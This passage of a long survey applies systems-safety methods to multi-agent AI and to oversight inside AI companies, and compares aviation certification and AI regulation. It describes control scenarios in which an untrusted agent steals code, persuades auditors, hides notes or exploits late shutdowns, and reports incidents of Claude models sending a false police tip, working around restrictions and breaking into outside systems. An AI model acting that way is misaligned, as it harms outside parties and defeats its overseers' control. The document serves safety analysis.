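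These are worst cases, and engineers may still be able to verify a particular group with a simple structure. Only two of the 38 studies verified systems with several agents. Both treated the whole system as a single machine, so they didn't cover what agents can achieve when each sees only part of the situation. Even with one agent, methods of this kind have handled plans of only about 5 to 30 actions. Among other directions, Dantas and colleagues recommend writing contracts between agents so that engineers don't have to examine every combination of states.

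Spera's check is fast because it leaves out timing, quantities and the agents' choices. The hospital could use it to find out that its two agents can leak a record, but would need a more detailed model or a test to learn whether they ever would.

### Testing the group

In May 2026, researchers, officials and AI companies met in Singapore to discuss AI safety, and their guidance on agents covers failures that arise when agents interact. They recommended that developers set rules for how agents delegate work and share information. Developers should also work out how an error could pass from one agent to another, build up over time, or affect many agents at once because they rely on the same component. Organizations that deploy agents should test for behaviour that emerges when the agents interact, even if each one has passed its own safety tests. Developers and deployers should both help to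 test across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure.

The hospital could run both agents together on invented patient records and check whether any are sent outside the hospital. It could also use Vaid's method of planting a message in which another agent has broken a rule and the system has approved the result. This second test needs only one agent at a time, so it takes little effort.

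Testing whole groups takes much more computation. Paliskara and colleagues are publishing 74 of their scenarios as a benchmark. Running all 74 once with a team of Opus 5 agents means processing about 3.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models work with. Developers have published few such tests. Apart from some basic ones for Opus 5, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in the safety reports that accompany new models.

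The hospital can at least test agents it controls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish this situation from two others. Several organizations may deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. In both cases, failures can arise that no single organization can prevent. If patients start using their own AI assistants to book appointments, the hospital will have to deal with agents it did not choose and cannot inspect, and which their developers may update at any time.

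## AI developers analysed as control systems

AI companies use their own agents to write code, run experiments and help monitor other agents. Such an agent may be able to change the code that the company's safeguards depend on, so besides good test results for the model, the company needs permissions that match the agent's task, monitors that detect what it does, and someone with the authority to stop it. STPA examines such commands and feedback. Two studies have applied it to AI companies, though neither had access to a real company's internal records.

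### An agent that might steal the code

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, in which they state what capabilities would make a model dangerous and what protections they would then add. They mention using workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts to find hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found no detailed description of a structured method for finding hazards in these frameworks, and tried STPA as a candidate.

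He took his scenario from *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Korbak and colleagues. In it, a language-model agent does research inside an AI company. It can read and change the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The danger is that it will send valuable code to outsiders. In this literature, "AI control" means safeguards that should work even if the model is trying to defeat them, a much narrower meaning than "control" has in STAMP.

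The company in the scenario has several safeguards. A program called the scaffold passes work between the agent and everything else, and clears the agent's memory between tasks. A weaker, trusted model and a second copy of the agent each rate how suspicious the agent's work looks, though the copy might collude with the agent. A human auditor inspects suspicious work, and a "blue team" of developers maintains the safeguards and can shut the agent down.

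Mylius listed six losses and concentrated on stolen intellectual property. He assumed that earlier work had already produced a list of 18 hazards, such as the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. After drawing the control structure and looking for unsafe commands, he traced four problems back to possible causes:

- The blue team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown, because managers want the research finished and security staff lack the authority to overrule them.
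- The scaffold orders a memory reset, but a bug leaves some of the memory intact and nothing checks the result.
- The auditor approves malicious work because the agent has persuaded them that it is harmless.
- The agent keeps notes between tasks in files that it is allowed to edit, and the code review doesn't look for this.

No test of the model alone would reveal the first problem, because it concerns who can overrule whom inside the company.

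These are new causes of hazards that Mylius took as given, so his study cannot show that STPA finds dangers that the companies' frameworks omit. It does show that STPA leads an analyst to causes that Korbak and colleagues had not made explicit, although they did not mean their sketch to be exhaustive. Mylius adds that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

Mylius also misclassifies two of his four problems under the rules of STPA. He lists the failed memory reset as a command that the scaffold did not give, but the scaffold gave it and it had no effect. He lists the auditor's mistake as an unsafe request for an audit, but the auditor made the wrong decision in response to a correct request. Both problems are still worth fixing, but Mylius values STPA partly because it lets a team trace each safeguard back to the danger it addresses, and misclassified entries make this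 harder.

### Turning the analysis into a safety case

Mylius proposes that companies use the results of STPA to build a safety case. For the research agent, the argument would run as follows:

1. The company claims that the agent is safe to deploy in a stated context.
2. It supports this by arguing that it will avoid each unacceptable loss, including the theft of its code.
3. It argues that it can avoid each loss by preventing the hazards that lead to it.
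4. For each hazard, it identifies the commands that prevent it, such as a shutdown by the blue team.
5. It lists the ways in which each command could be unsafe and the scenarios that could cause this.
6. It gives evidence that a safeguard deals with each scenario. For the delayed shutdown, this might be a drill in which security staff stopped an important project without asking its manager.

If the agent later gets access to email, the company can find the affected commands and revise only the parts of the argument that depend on them. But the argument can fail if any of its lists is incomplete. For example, if the team leaves out a hazard at the third step, the first claim can be false even if all the others are true.

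Mylius expects the analysis to take modest effort. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. Google reports that they found defects, and that fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He suggests that an AI company start with one or two people and a single threat, then compare their findings with those of its existing methods.

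### Controls that nobody is named to carry out

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) examines the risk of *loss of control* from coding agents inside a generic AI company. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

The researchers began with STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method related to STPA that examines a written description of how an organization is supposed to work. For each control, the analyst asks who carries it out, what feedback that person gets, and whether different people's responsibilities fit together. AI companies don't publish such a description, so the researchers wrote one using current laws and safety frameworks and risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

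Their analysis produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents are fairly detailed about monitoring. AI monitors read the agents' sessions and flag suspicious ones, other programs filter the results, and a small team of people reviews what remains. OpenAI reports that its monitor covers about 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic and that human review follows within about 30 minutes. Anthropic reports that its staff review roughly thirty summaries a week. Most of the gaps related to monitoring concern whether such numbers are adequate, such as whether the reviewers can keep up with the amount of new code.

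The documents are much less specific about who makes decisions. For four control actions, they name nobody to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on which internal resources a model may use
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and writing the summaries that California law requires
- pausing or restricting a model, or replacing it with a weaker trusted one, when confidence in it drops
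- reporting serious incidents to the regulator.

The documents also describe four automatic safeguards, such as lists of permitted commands, but do not identify who writes the policies behind them. Code reviewers examine one change at a time, so if staff add a hundred small exceptions to such a list, each may pass review even though nobody has approved the combined result.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents authorize a senior safety officer to deploy a model inside the company temporarily, before a full audit. Their claim that the documents name nobody with the matching authority to narrow deployment is overstated, because another entry in their own model lets the same officer "authorise or restrict" its scope. A smaller gap remains, since the documents don't say who can pause a model already in use when confidence in it drops.

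As the researchers acknowledge, somebody may have the job even if the public documents don't name them. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company stopped some of its work after a series of incidents, so somebody there evidently had the authority to do so. Outsiders still cannot tell from the documents who has that authority or what would lead them to use it.

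### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA part of their study, Carlucci and colleagues modelled three controllers: the safety and security staff, a software engineer, and the agent, which changes the company's code. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards don't match what the model can do. One unsafe control action is that the safety staff stop the agent only after it has produced something dangerous.

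This could happen without any component failure. The warning may sit in a queue before anyone reads it. The staff may recognize the danger at once but wait too long for approval to act. Even a quick stop may achieve little if automated systems have already copied the agent's code into other products.

Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds. If a person sees the warning after 30 minutes, the agent has taken another 180 actions. If approval takes another hour, the total is 540. A delay that would be short for a human programmer can therefore be long for an agent.

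The researchers' constraint is that oversight must be faster than the agent for any action that affects safety. Where that is impossible, the company should slow the agent down or hold back its output until someone has checked it. Holding back output resembles the batch reactor rule that the computer must confirm full cooling before releasing any catalyst. It also removes much of the speed that makes agents attractive, so managers will be under pressure to make exceptions.

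### How ordinary work weakens the safeguards

Carlucci and colleagues then used FRAM to examine how well-designed controls could degrade through normal work. They described the company as six connected functions, including writing code with the agent, reviewing changes and setting policy, and found four patterns.

One form of drift weakens several safeguards together. The policies that set an AI agent's permissions also set the alarm thresholds and the rules for review. Busy staff grant exceptions and remove alarms that have never caught anything, while the same number of reviewers must handle a growing number of code changes. A company that counts these safeguards as independent will overestimate its protection, for the reason Rasmussen gave about industrial plants.

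In the second pattern, a company replaces its model overnight while its monitors are still adjusted to the old one. The customer whose agent became easier to attack after an upgrade to GPT-4.1 had a similar problem.

In the third pattern, the agent's code gradually becomes the standard for judging its later work. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, and reads them again when it starts the next task. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of error, its tests may fail to detect that error too.

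The last pattern concerns the explanation an agent submits with its code. A reviewer who reads it first may check whether the code does what the explanation describes, without asking whether the company should want that. The researchers think this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

All four patterns are plausible, but they are inferences from public documents, and nobody has shown that they occur at any particular company. FRAM analysts are supposed to observe how people really work, but these researchers could study only how companies describe the work. The researchers did discard two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

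The researchers also used language models for part of the analysis. One model generated about 250 loss scenarios for the STPA, and another sorted them into about thirty general types. The researchers say they verified the scenarios independently. A model also helped to check the STECA findings and suggested patterns for the FRAM analysis. The researchers warn that using models may have skewed which dangers they considered. Their list of hazards includes the possibility that a system influences the safety criteria used to judge it, and using AI to analyse AI oversight carries a mild version of this problem.

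Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same documents. Human factors researchers likewise found limited consistency when people repeated an STPA analysis. Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their findings, because the public record doesn't show how often anything goes wrong. Testing the patterns would require a company's own figures over time, such as the number and age of its exceptions and the delay between an alarm and a response.

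### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a murder. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police.

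In *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes Claude submitting sensitive forms, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate how common such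 actions are.

In the Philadelphia case, the model sent invented information to a real police department when it could have left the form unsent or chosen a harmless task. Anthropic attributes most of the reported cases to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The false tip fits this description less well, because the published accounts don't mention any restriction that blocked the model. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

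Anthropic first contributed to the failures through the task it set, which had a model act on randomly chosen real websites, including some with forms whose submission has real consequences. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by clearly stating the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. The summary adds that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so clear instructions cannot be the only defence.

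Nothing stopped the model's form from reaching the police website. The company had a record of what the model had done, but no feedback from that record led anyone to act for more than two months. The spam label protected the investigators, but it may also have removed a chance of faster feedback, because an officer who read the tip might have tried to find out who sent it.

Part of the delay came from the order of the search. Rijo explains that a transcript review begun in July found most of the cases. Anthropic first examined cybersecurity tests, then other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and looked for severe incidents before milder ones. This order was sensible for a search that had started late, but a monitor running at the time might have caught the tip the same day.

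### Wrong beliefs about the internet

In an earlier group of incidents, the model's behaviour is easier to distinguish from the company's oversight. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

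In STAMP terms, both the company and the model had a wrong process model. The company's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search missed another set of transcripts with access, so the company did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged and found no further cases of similar severity.

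To test whether the models would have behaved well if someone had told them the truth, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. Correcting the configuration would have protected the other organizations, but the model's behaviour also needed attention.

### Would the analysis have predicted the tip?

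Carlucci and colleagues' table lists 35 general scenarios, including a controller that favours finishing a task over stopping, a warning that arrives late, and a process that works around a restriction. These three each match something in the October report. But the list is long and many of its scenarios are very broad, so most incidents would probably match at least one.

Their figures for delay were also much more optimistic. The 30 minutes came from OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents, while the Philadelphia case arose in a different company's tests. Oversight of the tip depended mainly on whether anyone was watching that kind of session at all. The researchers mention incomplete monitoring as a risk, but a company would need to list all its agents' activities to find the gaps.

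Both studies also define losses from the company's point of view. Mylius's list includes stolen intellectual property, lost productivity and damage to the company's reputation, though he says a full analysis might include losses to others. Carlucci and colleagues leave harm to society for a separate, higher-level analysis, because combining the two would make their study too diffuse. In either study, a false murder tip would count mainly as a threat to the company's reputation or legal position, whereas the Philadelphia police were concerned about victims, grieving families and investigators.

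The danger might have been easier to see if an analyst had included "people outside the company act on false information" among the losses at the first step. When she came to the command "submit a form", she would have had to ask when giving it could be dangerous. She could have answered "when the website is real and the information is invented" without having to think of the police.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one remedy, a program that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The program might not have stopped the tip, because a model with a task on public web pages was presumably meant to have internet access.

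After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked reliably. The company says these tools blocked every case in its report, which is encouraging but limited evidence because the developers already knew about those cases. Turning off access protects outside websites without anyone having to recognize a bad action, but it prevents the company from testing how its models behave on the real internet.

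### Agents that adapt to their controls

Critics can object that safety engineers developed these methods for systems that don't try to defeat their controls, such as a chemical reactor with a cooling program. An AI agent might learn how its controls work and look for a way around them.

The objection applies most directly to FRAM. Carlucci and colleagues concede that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and that an agent deliberately evading its monitors would violate that assumption. They rejected HAZOP partly because it isn't designed for adversaries, but by their own account FRAM has the same weakness. Their four patterns don't require a scheming agent, so the patterns could be real even if FRAM misses deliberate threats.

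STPA can more easily include an adversary. Mylius started with an agent that might scheme, and two of his four problems involve the agent persuading the auditor or keeping hidden notes. The method's four headings don't require the agent to be passive. An analyst can ask what happens if someone withholds a shutdown command, whether because of a broken alarm or a deceived auditor.

A list of scenarios gives less protection against an adversary than against accidents. Suppose there are 20 equally likely ways for an agent to cause a loss, and the company blocks 19 of them. The company stops an agent that blunders into one at random 95 percent of the time, but it never stops an agent that deliberately uses the gap. If the company closes that gap, the agent may search for another, so the analysis can become out of date as soon as the company acts on it.

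An adversary can also corrupt the feedback. If an agent behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, more tests will make the company more confident without making the agent safer.

The workers Rasmussen described also adapt to safety measures, but they do it to save time or effort and do not want to cause an accident. An analyst could therefore expect them to stop if they saw the danger, but could not expect that of an agent trying to cause the loss.

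In most of the known incidents, the AI behaved more like Rasmussen's workers. Anthropic found that in the four cybersecurity cases, Claude never tried to hide its actions or to do anything beyond solving the exercise. This is some evidence against deliberate deception in those cases, but investigators would also find it harder to detect an agent that did hide its actions.

A persistent agent is a problem even if it doesn't deceive anyone. If it looks for another route whenever it meets a restriction, it will test the company's controls far more thoroughly than random errors would. Engineers should therefore be cautious about trusting a restriction just because nobody has got past it by accident.

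One remedy is to combine STPA with a *red team*, a group that attacks the safeguards to test them. Korbak and colleagues' scenario includes one, but Mylius left its work out of his analysis, which covered only the period after deployment. A red team could use STPA to identify which commands and feedback matter most, then test whether they survive a determined attack. A more capable agent might still find a route the team missed. Cutting the internet connection would block any route that depends on it, whatever the agent intends, but someone has to check that the connection is really off, which it wasn't in the January test.

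## What certifiers and regulators approve

An AI company that analyses its own controls is judging its own work. In many dangerous industries, the law also requires a manufacturer or operator to convince an outside certifier or regulator, who must decide what to examine.

A regulator could approve the model that orders paracetamol on its own, assuming that every hospital will meet the conditions in the company's proof. She could approve a complete ordering product, including the program that adds up each patient's doses, assuming that hospitals will install and staff it as the maker expected. She could approve the product's use in one hospital, assuming that the hospital won't change much afterward. Or she could approve the company, assuming that a well-run company makes safe products. Approving each use would let her assess the system closest to where patients are treated, but every hospital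 would need a separate approval.

### Why the FAA certifies whole aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. It approves anything else, such as a flight computer and its software, only as part of one of these. Rushby explains that certifiers have to examine a component where it will interact with others.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes how engineers consider what would happen to the aircraft if a function such as fuel management stopped, went wrong or acted at the wrong time. They then classify each possible failure by its consequences. A "catastrophic" failure may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in ten million, and a "major" one once in 100,000. The aircraft must also be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure.

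The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing up an allowance for a whole fleet. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in ten ways, which makes 100 ways. If the fleet is to expect no more than about one such failure in its lifetime, each way can have a probability per hour of at most

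1 / (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹.

Rushby notes that modern fleets are much larger and fly more, but regulators have kept the figure. The calculation also depends on someone listing the possible failures and categorizing each one correctly.

When the analysis reaches a piece of software, its developers only have to show that it meets its requirements. DO-178B, the guidelines in force when Rushby first wrote, set 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and fewer for less critical software. The objectives cover areas such as reviews, tests and records. Satisfying more of them provides better evidence that the software meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are right.

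The system has worked well. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Like Leveson, he gives some of the credit to the slow pace of change in airliners. He also defends the FAA's practice of having manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. He says these employees can know their systems better than an outsider would, though the practice may look like a "fox guarding the henhouse".

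### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

An engine is also a component with its own certificate, which does not establish how the engine will affect a particular aircraft. When Boeing fitted larger engines to its 737 to make the 737 MAX, it found that in some conditions they pushed the nose up. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

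In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from this sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the company assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it immediately. Boeing therefore classed the failure as "major" in normal flight. It had pilots test this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would.

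But a false reading from the sensor also sets off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Boeing left these warnings out of the simulation. The real crews had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first. Neither they nor the crew of an earlier Lion Air flight, who landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, gives the expected reaction time as four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one Boeing pilot reacted within that time with a colleague's help. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked at the time whether Boeing should use the "catastrophic" category, since some pilots might be too slow. Boeing recorded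 the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA.

The test shows that the right category depended on how fast the pilot reacted. It doesn't settle how Boeing should have classed the failure in an ordinary climb, because the simulated aircraft was in a tightening turn. Classing the failure as "catastrophic" instead of "major" would have required Boeing to make it 10,000 times rarer, and would have ruled out a design that one faulty sensor could defeat. An assumption about pilots' reaction times therefore helped determine how many sensors the aircraft needed. International reviewers who examined the certification found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on those times.

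The FAA certified the whole aircraft, but its staff never had complete information about MCAS. The relevant documents were split between two certification plans, and by November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 plans to Boeing. In March 2016, Boeing changed MCAS to work at lower speeds and to move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. On the day managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the change, and the committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot knew either.

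Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. Putting one person or agency in charge of the whole aircraft achieves little if they aren't told how its parts interact.

Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee concluded from this that the regulations were inadequate. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alarm that could accompany a failure before they assume that pilots will respond correctly. The FAA (2024) has since revised its rules for the system safety assessments required of applicants.

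### A safety case that assumed safety

Aircraft software developers mostly follow a standard that lists the evidence they need. Rushby thinks a safety case can provide stronger assurance, because it can fit the particular system exactly and critics can see where its argument is weak. But its quality depends on whether its writers are looking for weaknesses.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, blamed fuel that leaked onto a hot pipe. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) traces the danger back decades, to a design that let fuel reach pipes at 400 degrees. The fire started in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not reach.

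The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The aircraft's manufacturer wrote it without involving the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods, few of whom knew it existed. When officials accepted the document, 40 percent of the risks had not received proper attention, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

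*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the inquiry's report, traced the safety case's failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the people who prepared the safety case set out to show from old documents that the aircraft was safe, rather than look for gaps.

Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because the aircraft were getting older, the RAF was using them more heavily, and earlier fuel leaks had come to seem normal. Someone looking for danger could have started with the places where fuel might touch something hot.

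Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the RAF to keep them short, write them in-house with the help of front-line staff, and rename them "risk cases". He also accepted advice from McDermid and his colleague Tim Kelly that the authors should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe.

Changing the name from "safety case" to "risk case" probably won't change much, since a company that wants approval can write a risk case in the same spirit. Involving the crews seems more useful, because they know how people really use the aircraft and have to fly in it. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had produced similar advice. A witness at the inquiry complained that auditors followed "paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

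### Earlier analysis or reusable parts

In *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, Leveson and Thomas (2023) think that certification has failed to adapt to software. Regulators have mainly responded by requiring more rigorous development, such as closer checks that the code meets its requirements. Leveson and Thomas object that this does nothing about wrong requirements, which they blame for most software-related accidents. They say formal proofs have the same limit, and that mathematical notation can make requirements harder for other experts to review.

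They also object to leaving safety checks until the end. Once a company has built an aircraft, a fundamental change is very expensive, so the company has an incentive to find a small patch it can defend as safe enough. They conclude that checking safety afterward is no longer practical for large, complex systems, and that engineers must design safety in from the beginning.

The criticism of requirements fits the MAX well, because MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a high sensor reading, as its designers intended. Rushby, who is much more sympathetic to formal methods, also attributes most software errors to bad requirements. But the MAX isn't a reason to give up later checks. A Boeing engineer asked the right question about pilots who react slowly more than four years before certification, and an independent reviewer who saw the test result later could still have acted on it. Leveson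 and Thomas also don't say how a regulator should certify systems without relying on probabilities.

Rushby has a different complaint, that examining every component again for each new aircraft is becoming "ruinously expensive". He wants certifiers to approve some components once and reuse the evidence. In December 2004, the FAA issued guidance on limited approval for reusable software. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that the scheme was optional and untried, and had many sceptics. Rushby later called it a weak mechanism.

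Rushby gives an example from security where approving parts works better. A device must encrypt every message before sending it over a network. If one large program does everything, a certifier has to examine all of it. He proposes separating the side that handles private messages from the side that handles the network, with only two routes between them. One route goes through the encryption unit. The other carries the address headers, which have to stay readable, and a small program checks that nothing else uses it. The certifier can then concentrate on those two routes and on whatever keeps the two sides apart.

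The parts of an aircraft can affect one another in many more ways. MCAS and the airspeed warning interacted through the pilots' attention, which no wiring diagram would show. A separate certificate for MCAS would have had to include the assumption that pilots respond within four seconds, and someone would have had to check whether this was still true with all the other alarms sounding. So even if the technical conditions for composition hold, the whole aircraft still needs approval, though modular approval reduces the work.

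### Models and systems in EU law

The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, separately from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than a certain amount of computation, the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the evidence concerns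 the model, though some concerns the developer's precautions.

The duties that the EU AI Act sets for a system depend on its use. For example, software that decides which emergency patients a hospital should treat first counts as high-risk. Its provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, test it, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. The hospital must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to supervise the system and monitor how it works. These duties produce evidence about the product and its deployment, and the provider's quality management is also reviewed. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, however, the provider assesses its own system, and no regulator equivalent to the FAA approves it.

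These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as sorting emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. Until then, the EU can enforce its rules on the most capable models but not most of its rules on the systems that contain them.

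Whether the Act covers testing inside an AI company is disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests. In early December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

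The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as tests of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent that reached the internet by accident. However, developers of models with systemic risk must address risks that arise from development as well as use. The exemption also seems to offer less protection when a company tests a model it already sells.

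### California and the unassigned whole

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is clearer about internal use. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade oversight. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, and report critical safety incidents. These requirements mostly produce evidence about the organization, and some about its models. The state doesn't approve models before release. Outsiders may also still be unable to tell who inside the company makes a decision, as the analysis of developers' public documents found.

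The law also sets a high threshold by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that harmed one patient in each of a hundred hospitals might not meet that threshold, because the harms could count as separate incidents.

Neither law requires anyone to analyse the hospital's agent that can read records together with its agent that can send email. The EU Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it resilient to errors that arise when it interacts with other systems. But each provider is responsible only for its own system, and an agent that sends email may not be high-risk.

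EU data protection law partly closes this gap by making the hospital responsible for its patients' records whatever software it uses, so the hospital has a reason to check the pair for leaks. This works because the law assigns responsibility for preventing a particular loss rather than for a particular product. If patients' own AI assistants competed for urgent appointments and some sick people missed out, it would be much harder to identify anyone responsible for the combined result.

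### Evidence that regulators don't yet have

Even a regulator with authority over the whole system would have trouble getting evidence about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform in real use or what risks it will pose there. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. The report describes layering safeguards so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them.

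The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) deals mainly with machines that sense their surroundings, such as self-driving cars. It concludes that current machine-learning components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems, partly because developers train them to do well on average. Suppose a camera system makes mistakes in 0.5 percent of ordinary scenes and 50 percent of scenes with heavy rain at night, which make up 1 percent of the total. Its overall error rate is

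0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.01,

so it is 99 percent accurate but useless on a wet night. The National Academies want developers to measure accuracy separately in each kind of situation, and to design the rest of the system to cope with the errors that remain. A car that can't identify an object ahead should slow down until it can.

This would give a regulator better evidence about how a component affects the system. But the car also needs to recognize when it has met something new, and engineers can test that ability only with examples they have already thought of. The National Academies found that nobody can check before deployment whether those examples represent what the car will meet. The Academies therefore want developers to keep looking for unfamiliar situations after release and to retrain the system to handle them. A regulator who approved the original car would then have to decide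 whether the approval still applies to the retrained one.
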